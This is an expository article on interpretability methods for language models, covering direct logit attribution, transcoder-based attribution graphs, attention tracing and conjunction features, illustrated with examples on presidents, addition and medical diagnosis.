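The researchers tested the importance of each mechanism by removing only its direct contribution to the logits. The rest of the model ran as usual, so later components could not compensate. Every removal increased the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability, but the size of the increase depended on the relation. For sports, removing the subject heads' contribution increased the loss by 17%, and removing the MLP layers' contribution increased it by 483%. For the main nutrient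 in a food, removing the relation heads' contribution increased it by 11%, compared with 191% for the subject heads. The average shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to any single question. They also leave out several components that lowered the correct answer's logit.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn to add evidence this way because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one deep one. The softmax also limits the effect of small mistakes, since a little support for "tennis" hardly changes the probabilities if "basketball" is several logits ahead.

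The presidential prompt goes beyond what they tested, because none of the ten relations involved a date. With the United States as the subject and "president" as the relation, every US president is in both S and R, so those two sets of contributions cannot distinguish Obama from Bush. The year would have to supply a third set.

### What later work confirms and corrects

The same paper contains the first sign that this account is incomplete. GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b all had the three types of head, but relation heads in Pythia-6.9b often favoured the correct answer. One promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it drew only on the relation's tokens. When the researchers stopped those tokens from copying anything from the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for everyone. It had therefore been using information about the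 subject that had already reached the relation's tokens.

The larger model was thus combining the two sources before the final position. Attribution by source token would attribute to the relation information that came from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Each answer had to fit the subject and the relation without repeating an earlier one. They also split attention outputs by source token, in a version of the method that they call Token Lens.

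In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the logit of the subject's own name at the final position. From there to the late layers, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the answers already given, and the MLPs lowered them further. The models therefore apply the rule against repetition by first promoting every suitable answer and then suppressing the used ones.

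This supports the view that models add up separate contributions, but it gives the MLPs a different role. In Pythia-2.8b, the MLPs' direct contribution barely depended on the subject, but in the newer models, blocking the final position's attention to the subject reduced how much the MLPs added to the correct answers. These MLPs seem to promote a general type of answer and also use the subject to find particular answers.

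The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ as well as the models. Yan and Jia also analysed only lists with three correct answers and used one prompt template per model and dataset. They could not tell whether an MLP was recalling a fact or amplifying one already in the residual stream.

Niwa and colleagues' results on dates suggest the same thing, since the year information that arrives directly at the final position favours no answer until the MLPs there act on it. On that route, an MLP may combine the year with other information before promoting "Obama". The year does not add its own separate amount to that name's score. The last step is still a sum, as in any transformer, but some of the terms already depend on more than one constraint.

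Subtraction may be unusual outside tasks that need it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied 100 pairs of positions per model in ordinary text. The last four tokens were the same in both positions, but earlier context led the model to two different confident predictions. When the word that won in one context lost in the other, the components still raised its logit overall in at least 95% of pairs. They raised the winner's logit more, giving it a median lead of three to five logits. Oskin searched for components that specifically lowered the loser's logit and found none, since the negative contributions to it were no different from those to any other word. This fits the invented example, in which Bush loses because Obama's total is higher and nothing lowers Bush's. It doesn't contradict the results on lists, where the task requires the model to exclude words it would otherwise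 favour.

Other researchers have adopted the additive account. Popovič and Färber's (2026) summary of how factual recall works includes several mechanisms that combine additively. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses the same three-way classification of heads. Its researchers re-implemented the classification because the original code was not public.

However, several contributions to the same answer do not always come from different constraints. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that a model can retrieve one fact through several distinct sets of layers that do the same job. Some terms in the sum may therefore be near-duplicates, which would make the answer more robust without adding a new constraint. Direct logit attribution alone can't detect this, because two components that each add 2 logits to "Obama" get the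 same score whether one responds to the country and the other to the year, or both respond to the country.

### What direct logit attribution misses

The method treats σ as fixed, but σ depends on the whole final vector. Removing a component changes the vector's size and therefore the scale of everything else. The component's true direct effect takes this into account:

DE(c, w) = u(w) · x / σ − u(w) · (x − c) / σ′

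where x is the final vector and σ′ is its size without c. Suppose that u(w) · x is 12, u(w) · c is 4 and σ is 2. Direct logit attribution gives the component 4/2 = 2 logits. If removing it lowers the size to 1.6, the logit falls from 12/2 = 6 to 8/1.6 = 5, so the direct effect is only 1.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 stretches of text. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to use a constant in place of σ, and the error fell to zero. The error was 58% in a control model fine-tuned without this change, so normalisation caused it.

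An explanation can still be right despite an error of that size. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares the two kinds of measurement for neurons that influence which two-digit year GPT-2 predicts. Both showed essentially the same pattern across years and differed only in magnitude. Claims about which words a component favours are probably safer than claims about its exact share of a logit.

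The method fails altogether for neurons that act mainly through σ. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains neurons, called confidence neurons, that have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of them at their average activity, the original model's predictions got worse, while the version without normalisation was unaffected. These neurons influence how far ahead the top word is, yet they hardly favour one word over another when measured by direct logit attribution.

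Percentages depend on how researchers treat negative contributions. Oskin split logits into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word added up to a median of seven times the net total. In a 12-layer model that he trained, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total. With signs ignored, reaching 90% of the total took almost 24,000 components, about half of those in the model. Much of this cancellation takes place inside whole heads and layers, so it probably affects the shares in Pythia-2.8b less. But those shares also depend on leaving out the negative components.

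The method also ignores everything a component does through later ones. A head that copies "2014" to the final position may directly add almost nothing to the logit of "Obama", even if the model could not answer without it. The method instead credits whichever late component writes the name. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) checks for such indirect effects in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the 45 components with the highest direct effects and used activation patching to measure each one's total effect, including what it did through later components. They warn that indirect effects can cancel or even reverse a direct effect.

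In the opposite case, direct logit attribution counts a component's output even though later layers remove it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which the output of one first-layer head stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write roughly its negative and remove about 90% of it. Direct logit attribution assigns a large contribution to the first-layer head and a large opposite one to the erasing heads, although together they have little effect on the prediction.

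The researchers then built prompts on which the first head appeared to help. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head favoured "bottom" over "top". But it favoured "bottom" just as much when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so its preference did not depend on the prompt. Other heads with high scores on the same prompts lost their apparent contribution under this test.

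Janiak and colleagues recommend combining the method with activation patching and using varied prompts with different correct answers. For the presidential example, that means repeating the attribution with 2004 in place of 2014 and France in place of the United States. A component that adds 2 logits to "Obama" every time is contributing to his prior regardless of the constraints.

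## Tracing which features feed which

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. It includes indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses, such as a feature for 2014 activating another feature that promotes "Obama". Researchers usually replace the model's original MLP layers with transcoders first, because the nonlinear step in those layers makes it unclear how much each input contributes to an output.

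### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A standard transcoder replaces one MLP layer. Let x(k) be the vector that enters the MLP at layer k, and f(k) the list of feature activations there. Leaving out constant terms, the transcoder computes

f(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

m̂(k) = D(k) f(k)

Each row of the encoder matrix E(k) is the direction that one feature reads from the stream. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. The decoder matrix D(k) contains the directions that the features write. The weighted sum of these directions, m̂(k), approximates the MLP's output, m(k).

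Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

m̂(k) = D(1→k) f(1) + D(2→k) f(2) + … + D(k→k) f(k)

Training minimises the squared difference between m̂(k) and m(k), summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature's penalty is proportional to tanh(c × ‖d‖ × f), where f is its activation, ‖d‖ is the combined length of the vectors it writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalised hardly more than a moderately active one, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active.

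Letting each feature write to several layers makes the graphs simpler. In many models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially longer with depth, so a model has to keep strengthening a piece of information for later layers to pick it up. Standard transcoders add a separate feature each time this happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

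However, the simpler graph can misrepresent the original model. In the standard version, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph hides this interaction. It also places a feature at the layer it reads from, even if much of its effect comes from writing to the last few MLP outputs. Cross-layer graphs can therefore make late processing look early, which limits their use as evidence about what the last layers do.

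### Building the graph

The simplest replacement model uses m̂(k) in place of m(k) at every layer. Errors in one layer affect the next, and even with the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction only about half the time.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. At every position and layer, they add an error node equal to m(k) − m̂(k), the part of the MLP output that the features do not reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation term σ at their values from the original run. Every activation and logit then exactly matches its value in the original model on that prompt.

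The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The effect of one feature on the input of another is therefore linear, and the edge from source s to target t is

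edge(s → t) = f(s) × w(s → t)

The weight w adds up every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads. For a route through a single head, it is

w = α × e(t) · M d(s)

where d(s) is the direction that the source writes, M is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, α is its attention weight and e(t) is the direction that the target reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for 2014 is active at strength 5 and that a head at "was" gives the year's token an attention weight of 0.5. If e(t) · M d(s) is 1, the edge is 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

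The graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An edge directly from a feature to a logit is a form of direct logit attribution that also includes what later heads copy from that feature.

A feature's input before thresholding is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Obama" feature receives 2.5 from the date, 1.5 from a "say a president" feature and 1.0 from the country, for a total of 5. Whether it needs more than one of these inputs to activate depends on its threshold, which the edges do not show.

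### Influence through several steps

Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's overall importance by adding up its effects through every path to the output. They first take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so the shares add up to 1. In the example above, the edges 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A matrix A stores these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, since it multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. The total over paths of every length is

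B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The two forms are equal because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The series comes to an end because edges only lead forward through the network.

A small graph for the presidential prompt might have these shares, all invented:

| Target | President | Date | Country | "Say a president" | "Say Obama" |
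|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a president" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Say Obama" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Logit for "Obama" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The row of B for the logit then gives each node's influence on the answer:

| Node | Direct | Through later nodes | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Obama" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Date | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.45 |
| President | 0 | 1.0 × 0.31 = 0.31 | 0.31 |
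| "Say a president" | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Country | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.24 |

Direct edges alone would give the date a score of 0.10 and the president node a score of zero. If the graph includes several candidate words, the method averages their rows, weighted by each word's probability.

The influences of the date, the president and the country add up to 1 because every path in this graph starts at exactly one of them. Adding influences at different depths can count the same path twice. For example, the path from the date through "say Obama" to the logit has a strength of 0.35, which is part of both the date's 0.45 and the 0.70 for "say Obama". All five influences add up to 2.01, which is the average number of steps in a path through this graph, not a share of the total influence.

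The influence calculation also uses absolute values, so a feature that lowers the logit of "Obama" can have as much influence as one that raises it. An influence of 0.24 for the country doesn't mean that removing it would lower the logit by 24%, since its removal might push "say Obama" below its threshold. Still, on a sample of 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

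### Replacement and completeness

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

Completeness measures the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors. Replacement measures the share of influence that reaches the output along paths with no errors at all. If every node receives 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the paths are, but replacement falls to 0.9³ ≈ 73% for paths of three steps and 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% for paths of seven.

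This may explain much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders, whose paths are shorter. On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", where the answer was "telephone", cross-layer and standard transcoders had almost equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the cross-layer version had a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37).

### Pruning

About a hundred features are active on each token, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. They prune edges by a similar rule, with a threshold of 98%. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

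The thresholds are arbitrary. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, different settings for nodes gave these results, with removed nodes counted as errors:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers say the thresholds correspond only very roughly to a percentage of the influence on the logits. One reason is that the ranking adds up influence across depths, which counts some paths more than once.

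Pruning can also remove a constraint that the answer depends on. If the example graph's nodes were all features, the 80% rule would keep "say Obama", the date and one of the two president nodes. It would drop the country, which has the least influence, even though the answer might change without it. In real graphs, which contain many more nodes, a constraint represented by several weak features could disappear in the same way.

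### Grouping by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In a graph for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the answer, so the researchers combined the three features into one feature group.

The strength of the edge from a source group to a target group is a weighted average of the total input that each target feature receives from the source group. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group have more weight in the average.

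Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, putting together those that activated on similar text, had similar effects on the output or had similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to examine. They tried automated clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They acknowledge that manual grouping is subjective and probably loses information, and they did not measure how coherent their groups were. Lindsey and colleagues reduced one source of bias by settling their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

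### Automated grouping

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them. The method records where each feature is most active in each one, and fixed rules then sort the features into four roles:

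- dictionary features, which respond to the same word across prompts
- concept features, which respond to a small family of related words
- relationship features, whose activity is spread over the prompt
- "say X" features, which are most active on function words just before a particular content word

The new prompts clarify what a feature does when a single prompt leaves it ambiguous. On "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one layer-20 feature in Gemma 2 2B was most active at "is", so it could have been detecting that word. In the new prompts, it was most active on various function words just before "capital", and the rules labelled it "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a group.

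The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the method put 458 of them into eight groups. Here the scores measure how much influence passes through grouped features, so everything left ungrouped counts against them:

| Grouping | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompts | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automated version covers more of the computation, but it also uses more than 20 times as many features. Neither score measures whether the groups make sense, so the table is only weak evidence that the automated grouping is better. Swap tests on the original model are more informative. The two methods did about equally well on these, with 40 successes out of 49 for the automated groups and 38 for the handmade ones. Both sets of tests used automated groups for the state being replaced, because people had labelled only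 the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo refined their thresholds on pilot examples and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to group features. GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches and revises the result. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. Fully annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

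Patel and colleagues compared their automated feature groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to a given group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human-made groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. In a second test, the model had to pick out texts that activated a group's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the automated method forms its groups from the same kind of description that the first test uses.

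The method found a group for the missing state or country in 97 of 100 further prompts that, like the Dallas example, require an unstated intermediate step. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the method failed to group them, and in the third they were absent from it.

These prompts are relatively simple. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established. The method also ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its edges. In the presidential prompt, a group called "United States" might therefore combine features at the country's tokens with features at "was". The graph would then no longer show when information about the country reaches the final position.

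Researchers can search many graphs when annotating each one takes little effort. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and used GPT-5.4 to help narrow them to ten for people to review. They considered two of the ten interesting. In one, separate groups for several award categories were active at once as the model completed "won the Academy Award for Best".

### What the graphs leave out

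Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Their published case studies come from these successes.

Error nodes are one reason tracing can fail. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them.

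The graphs also include only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why it answered, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph doesn't include them. Similarly, if the date suppressed a "say Bush" feature, that feature would be missing from the graph for the 2014 prompt. Comparing it with the graph for the 2004 prompt could reveal the feature, because it would be active there.

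### The attention blind spot

A graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why a head copies from one position instead of another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output, but it doesn't show why heads at the second "Aunt" copied from that token. Ameisen and colleagues report that this gap made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

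On the presidential prompt, a head at "was" might copy the year because information about the role, already present at that position, makes the year relevant. The graph would attribute the resulting edge to the date but omit the role's part in creating it. Chughtai and colleagues found few heads in Pythia-2.8b whose attention to the subject clearly depended on the relation, which suggests the omission may be small in that model for simple facts that do not involve a date.

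Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at the query position, where it writes, and the key position, where it may copy from, with a matrix W between them. If sparse autoencoders split both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

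score = Σ f(i) × f(j) × (d(i) · W d(j)) + terms for biases and errors

Here i is a feature at the query position and j is a feature at the key position. The researchers list the largest terms to find which feature pairs made the head attend to a token. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 pairs.

Each term is zero unless both features are active, so attention scores can respond to a combination of features even if no single feature represents it. Kamath and colleagues studied the question of whether a banana is yellow. They found heads whose scores rose when a "yellow" feature at the query position met a "banana" feature at the key position, and these heads contributed to the answer "Yes". Other heads, whose scores rose for "red" and "banana", contributed to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with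 the colour in the question.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts or uncles in the attention scores of selected heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The method also needs to determine which heads are responsible for each edge. This is difficult if the two features are many layers apart, because information can pass through a different combination of heads on each route. With 16 heads per layer, five layers already allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes if each step uses either one head or none. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. A head's contribution to the edge from s to t is then

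α × f(s) × f(t) × (d(t) · M d(s))

with α and M as before. The disadvantage is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may apply only to very similar prompts.

The method explains attention scores but not the full attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to "2014" partly because other tokens have low scores. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Error nodes can also leave the explanation incomplete. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, but error nodes hid most of the computation behind those features.

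Another approach is to train the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that needed about one-sixteenth as many pairs of query and key positions to account for 90% of the attribution. This cut the time to compute one graph from several hours to several minutes. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original.

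### Open tools and other kinds of graph

Most of the 2026 work on small open models relies on circuit-tracer, an open library from 2025 that computes attribution graphs. Training the transcoders used in these graphs takes more compute than producing the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

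*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes the results to circuit-tracer. The researchers trained one with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. For Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. The library still freezes attention, and they list attention attribution as future work.

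Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid transcoders in *ADAG* by building graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, and they apply the method to models as large as Qwen3 32B. Their calculation leaves the model's output on the prompt unchanged, so they do not need to train a substitute. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave more interpretable units than neurons did, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activity. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the transcoder approach to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, but experts must still derive the final circuit from each graph.

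A graph can also trace a target other than a word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next token. Removing features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed that token every time and barely affected the probe's score.

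The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma, and removing them in Llama 3.2 1B had almost no effect on the probe's score. But the toxicity result shows that a graph for the next token can omit a concept that the model represents. For the presidential prompt, a probe for the year at "was" could help trace how the date gets there, which would be useful for studying the direct route that Niwa and colleagues identified.

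## Features that respond to combinations

Adding separate contributions from the role, the country and the date is not enough to identify the US secretary of state in 1820. The answer is John Quincy Adams, but James Monroe also meets all three conditions if a model checks them one at a time, because he had been secretary of state until 1817 and was in office as president in 1820.

Suppose that each constraint adds 2 logits to every candidate who meets it. Adams and Monroe each meet three constraints, so both reach 6, and doubling the contributions takes both to 12. In either case, the man with the higher prior wins. Addition produces a soft intersection, in which larger contributions only help candidates who meet every constraint beat those who fail at least one.

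A model could break this particular tie with unequal contributions, for example if "secretary of state" added more to Adams than to Monroe. That fails when two people have swapped posts, as Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev did in Russia:

| Post | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Medvedev | Putin |
| Prime minister | Putin | Medvedev |

Let r be the amount by which a role raises Putin's logit relative to Medvedev's, and d the amount by which a year does. The two questions whose answer is Putin require r(president) + d(2014) > 0 and r(prime minister) + d(2010) > 0, so the sum of all four terms must be positive. The two whose answer is Medvedev require r(president) + d(2010) < 0 and r(prime minister) + d(2014) < 0, so the same sum must be negative. Separate contributions from the role and the year therefore can't answer all four questions correctly, and the model has to combine the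 role with the year before contributions to the logits are summed.

### How one unit joins two inputs

A single unit with a threshold can respond to a combination of two features. If each input is either 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Without the threshold, the unit would just add the inputs, so each would affect the output whether or not the other was present.

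Let x₁ represent "secretary of state" and x₂ represent "1820", and suppose that the joining unit adds 4 to the logit for Adams per unit of activity. When both inputs are present, its activity is 0.5, so it adds 2. Adams then has a logit of 8 and Monroe has 6, which gives Adams a probability of 88% if they are the only candidates. If the question is about the president in 1820, x₁ is 0 and the unit adds nothing to the logit for Adams.

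Real features vary in strength, so one strong feature can produce the same output as two weaker ones together. If x₁ alone reaches 2, the joining unit outputs 0.5, as it does when both inputs are 1. Whether a unit detects a combination therefore depends on the usual range of its inputs as well as on its threshold.

Many units probably lie between joining and pooling. One example is max(0, x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.3x₄ − 0.8). The input x₁ can activate this unit alone, x₂ can activate it with x₃ or x₄ but not alone, and x₃ and x₄ together are not enough. The unit computes a weighted sum of evidence with a cut-off, and no single input is necessary.

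### Addition

Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence of conjunction features in a large model, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues plotted how active features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends on the numbers' last digits appears as a grid on the plot, while one that depends on their total appears as diagonal lines.

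"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. On the precise path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for sums near 92. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

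The lookup feature is a true conjunction, at least within two-digit addition. The 10,000 sums include cases such as 36 + 58 and 35 + 59, in which only one number has the right last digit, so the plot, unlike a single prompt, shows how the feature responds when one input is missing.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, a unit's input is a sum of one term for each number. Writing p for that input,

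p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Suppose a unit adds a separate contribution from each digit and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its totals for those pairs add up to a positive number. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the unit can't detect only sums equal to 5. The same arithmetic rules out separate contributions in the Russian example. Combining the digits in two steps avoids this problem. Lookup features each detect one pair of digits, and later features pool the pairs. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs.

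Interventions on the original model support the division into two paths. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the precise path weakened, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This answer keeps the original tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. However, the same intervention on "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the expected 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

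The paths combine partly in a feature for sums ending in 95 and partly in the logits, where the lookup feature for 6 + 9 directly promotes numbers ending in 5. Reversing the "95" feature spread the prediction over a band of numbers, perhaps because the feature for sums near 92 was still active. The last step is therefore at least partly a weighted sum, but these results do not show whether the "95" feature strictly needs both paths.

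Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the very last layers. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs do not show which layers perform the lookup step, because they arrange nodes by the length of the longest path from the prompt rather than by layer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identifies the layers involved in addition in GPT-J, which represents numbers as points on a helix. MLP layers 14–18 mainly read the two numbers and construct their sum, while layers 19–27 mainly read the sum and write the answer to the logits. GPT-J has 28 layers, so it combines the numbers about half to two-thirds of the way through.

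The 6 + 9 lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the prediction through the sum features, so direct logit attribution would have underestimated its effect.

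A lookup feature's output can be an intermediate result. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote "9", but they also feed later features that use 9 to get to 27.

Even features for addition were difficult to label. Using ordinary text alone, Ameisen and colleagues first thought a 6 + 9 feature detected any sum ending in 5, so they mistook a feature that responds to one combination for one that responds to many. Researchers have no grid of all possible inputs for illnesses or political offices, as they do for addition.

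### Diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a serious pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active.

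Pregnancy features were the strongest inputs to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure features. The other findings contributed much less. This looks like a weighted sum, but it could also be a conjunction, because the edges don't show the features' thresholds.

Suppressing the preeclampsia features also weakened the features for its symptoms. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features affect the answer, but it doesn't show how they combine their inputs. To find that out, researchers would have to change the patient's pregnancy status and blood pressure separately and record the features' activity each time.

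Some of the features in the preeclampsia group are most active on the word "preeclampsia" itself, so they probably don't require a list of symptoms. More likely, each responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so different inputs can activate it. In the graph, this step comes after the features for the patient's condition and before those for further symptoms, but the graph doesn't show which layers are involved.

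In another case, about a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure got input from those for breathlessness and swelling. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active but got only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, so the graph leaves much of their activity unexplained.

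### Refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku has general "harmful request" features that are active for many kinds of harm. To find what feeds them, Lindsey and colleagues used a measure of average influence over many texts. For a source i and a target j, it is

influence(i → j) = V(i → j) × E[f(i) f(j)] / E[f(j)]

Here V is the fixed weight between the two features, f is a feature's activity and E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction measures how active the source tends to be when the target is active. The strongest sources included features for specific kinds of harm, and these features were mostly active in ordinary text.

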